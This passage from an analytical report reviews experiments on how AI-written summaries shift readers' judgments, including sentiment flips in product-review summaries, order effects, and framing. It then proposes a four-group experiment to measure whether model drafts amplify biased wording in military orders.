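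Alessa and colleagues added an experiment with readers after a peer reviewer objected that the first version of the paper had none. Participants read either an original product review that was neutral or negative, or a model's summary that had wrongly made it positive. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that there were 70 participants and that the products included headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said they would buy the product about 84 percent of the time after reading the summary and 52 percent after reading the review. They would also pay 4.5 percent more for it after reading the summary. The paper's abstract says participants were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62 percent.

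This effect is large, and the error resembles hardening, since a summary that turns a mixed review into a good one drops the reviewer's doubts. But the researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only about 4 percent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If those raise purchases by 32 points and the rest have no effect, the average effect across all summaries is 0.04 × 32, or about 1.3 points. The rest would have some effect, though, possibly in the other direction, because the most common change was from positive to neutral.

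The experiment also compared a summary with a full review, so the texts differed in length as well as tone. A group that read accurate summaries would have shown how much of the gap came from tone.

Newer models did not do better on the sentiment test. Alessa and colleagues added Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 4B at another reviewer's request, and both changed the label more often than most of the older models had. These two models are small by current standards, however, so the results are weak evidence about the models that staffs use in late 2026.

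### Whether people read the summary or the sources first

Officers can usually open the documents behind a draft, so it matters whether reading them undoes the draft's influence. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 people and four products from Amazon. Participants rated a product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers had edited Amazon's summaries by hand to make a favorable and an unfavorable version of each.

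In the study's statistical model, a summary read before the reviews moved people's attitudes an estimated 0.9 points or so toward its verdict, compared with about 0.4 points for one read afterward. Among summaries read first, unfavorable ones moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and favorable ones by about 0.3, perhaps because the seller's description had left attitudes little room to improve.

The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided with the reviews, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to side with the summary. This is encouraging for a staff that reads its sources, even if it reads them late.

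The researchers call the order effect anchoring, but a sensible reader might behave the same way, because someone who has just read four reviews learns much less from a summary than someone who has read only an advertisement. The study also mainly measured how far people's views moved immediately after reading each source, rather than how close they stayed to the first source.

In about 28 percent of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary had influenced them more. Officers may also misjudge how much an AI draft influences them, as Shalev apparently misjudged the influence of the Israeli concept.

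The participants had to read four short reviews to finish the survey, but a tired major doesn't have to read all of a packet like those in MA-Bench.

Larger experiments have found that summaries also influence opinions on public questions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results with or without an AI summary, and those who saw one reported attitudes closer to its position. The experiment in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* comes closer to testing both steps, because the researchers did not have to introduce the slant themselves. In it, 1,912 people read about two historical events in either GPT-4o's default summaries or the matching Wikipedia entries. The summaries influenced readers' opinions, though the researchers described the effects as modest.

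### Cases where models or readers resisted bias

Models sometimes remove a slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles by three browsers and found them broadly accurate, less politically biased than the articles and less negative in tone. A staff would welcome the accuracy and reduced bias, but the softer tone could cause trouble if a summary turned a patrol leader's alarm about a village into a calm sentence about local activity.

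Software can also be designed to detect anchoring. Last cites a 2022 study by Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues on people who make a series of similar decisions, such as university admissions. Their system detected when earlier cases were influencing a later decision, and could then flag that decision or present the cases differently. It reduced bias by monitoring people's judgments rather than drafting judgments for them. In Last's own study, one of the models, Claude Sonnet, scored 11.5 out of 15 for planning quality, above the 10.3 that Last estimated for the professionals.

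In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants left their rating unchanged about half the time after reading a summary. Last also cites work by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on public officials, who did not defer blindly to algorithms but were more inclined to follow advice that matched what they already believed. If officers do the same, a draft would do most harm where it repeats the staff's existing view, and comparing the staff's opinions before and after they read it would show almost no change.

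*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested opposite wordings of the same topics. The wording affected people's initial beliefs on two topics but had no significant effect on how far they later changed their minds. This counts against the idea that framing stops people from responding to evidence. But two groups that start apart and move equally far in the same direction also finish apart. A staff could respond normally to the photograph of the cracked pier and still favor the bridge more than a staff given the other draft.

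The same study found that wording did affect the belief changes of some simulated participants, including those played by Claude Opus 4.6. Simulated officers would therefore be a poor substitute for real ones in the experiment.

Knowing a subject may not protect readers from being influenced by the style of a claim. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people judged claims presented in different styles. Style affected how often they accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on their acceptance of true ones, and this held among people who said they knew the topic well. They rated their own familiarity, so some may have known less than they thought.

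### Why the two steps do not add up to a chain

These results show bias passing from documents to models and from models to readers. Together they suggest that a narrowly written order could narrow a staff's thinking, but the size of that effect depends on quantities nobody has measured.

Suppose a program office gave its planners a draft by one of Last's models. The draft would recommend the single step 96 percent of the time, while planners working alone would choose it 23 percent of the time. If half of the planners adopted the recommendation and the rest chose as before, 59 percent would choose the single step. If only one in ten adopted it, 30 percent would, and the draft would have little effect. Last didn't show the models' answers to anyone, so either adoption rate is possible. The shopping experiments can't show which is more realistic, because their participants had no training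 in the subject, nothing at stake and no colleagues to ask.

Officers also read the order directly. Between 42 and 57 percent of the professionals chose the 48-month schedule without using a model. If a staff reads a model's draft and then plans around the bridge, the division's wording alone may have caused that, and the model is responsible only for any bias it added.

Measuring that addition takes four groups of staffs. Two would get an order to seize the highway bridge, and two would get an order to get the division across the river, with the same annexes. Within each pair, one group would also get a model's draft. If the bridge wording raises the share of staffs that consider only the bridge by 20 percentage points without drafts and by 35 points with them, the drafts have added 15 points to the order's effect. If the increase with drafts is only 10 points, the model has weakened the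 order's effect, as the browsers did with political slant.

The staffs in such an experiment would have to argue as real ones do, because debate could change the result in either direction. In an invented example, five officers each have a 30 percent chance of noticing that the bend upstream is missing. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If reading the same draft first cuts each officer's chance to 10 percent, the group's chance falls to 41 percent. A draft with a moderate effect on individuals could therefore have a large effect on a staff.

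The officer who notices a problem must also persuade the others, including anyone like the War College player who kept defending Donovan's plan. A good chief of staff would settle that argument quickly, but it might never happen if the staff is deferential.
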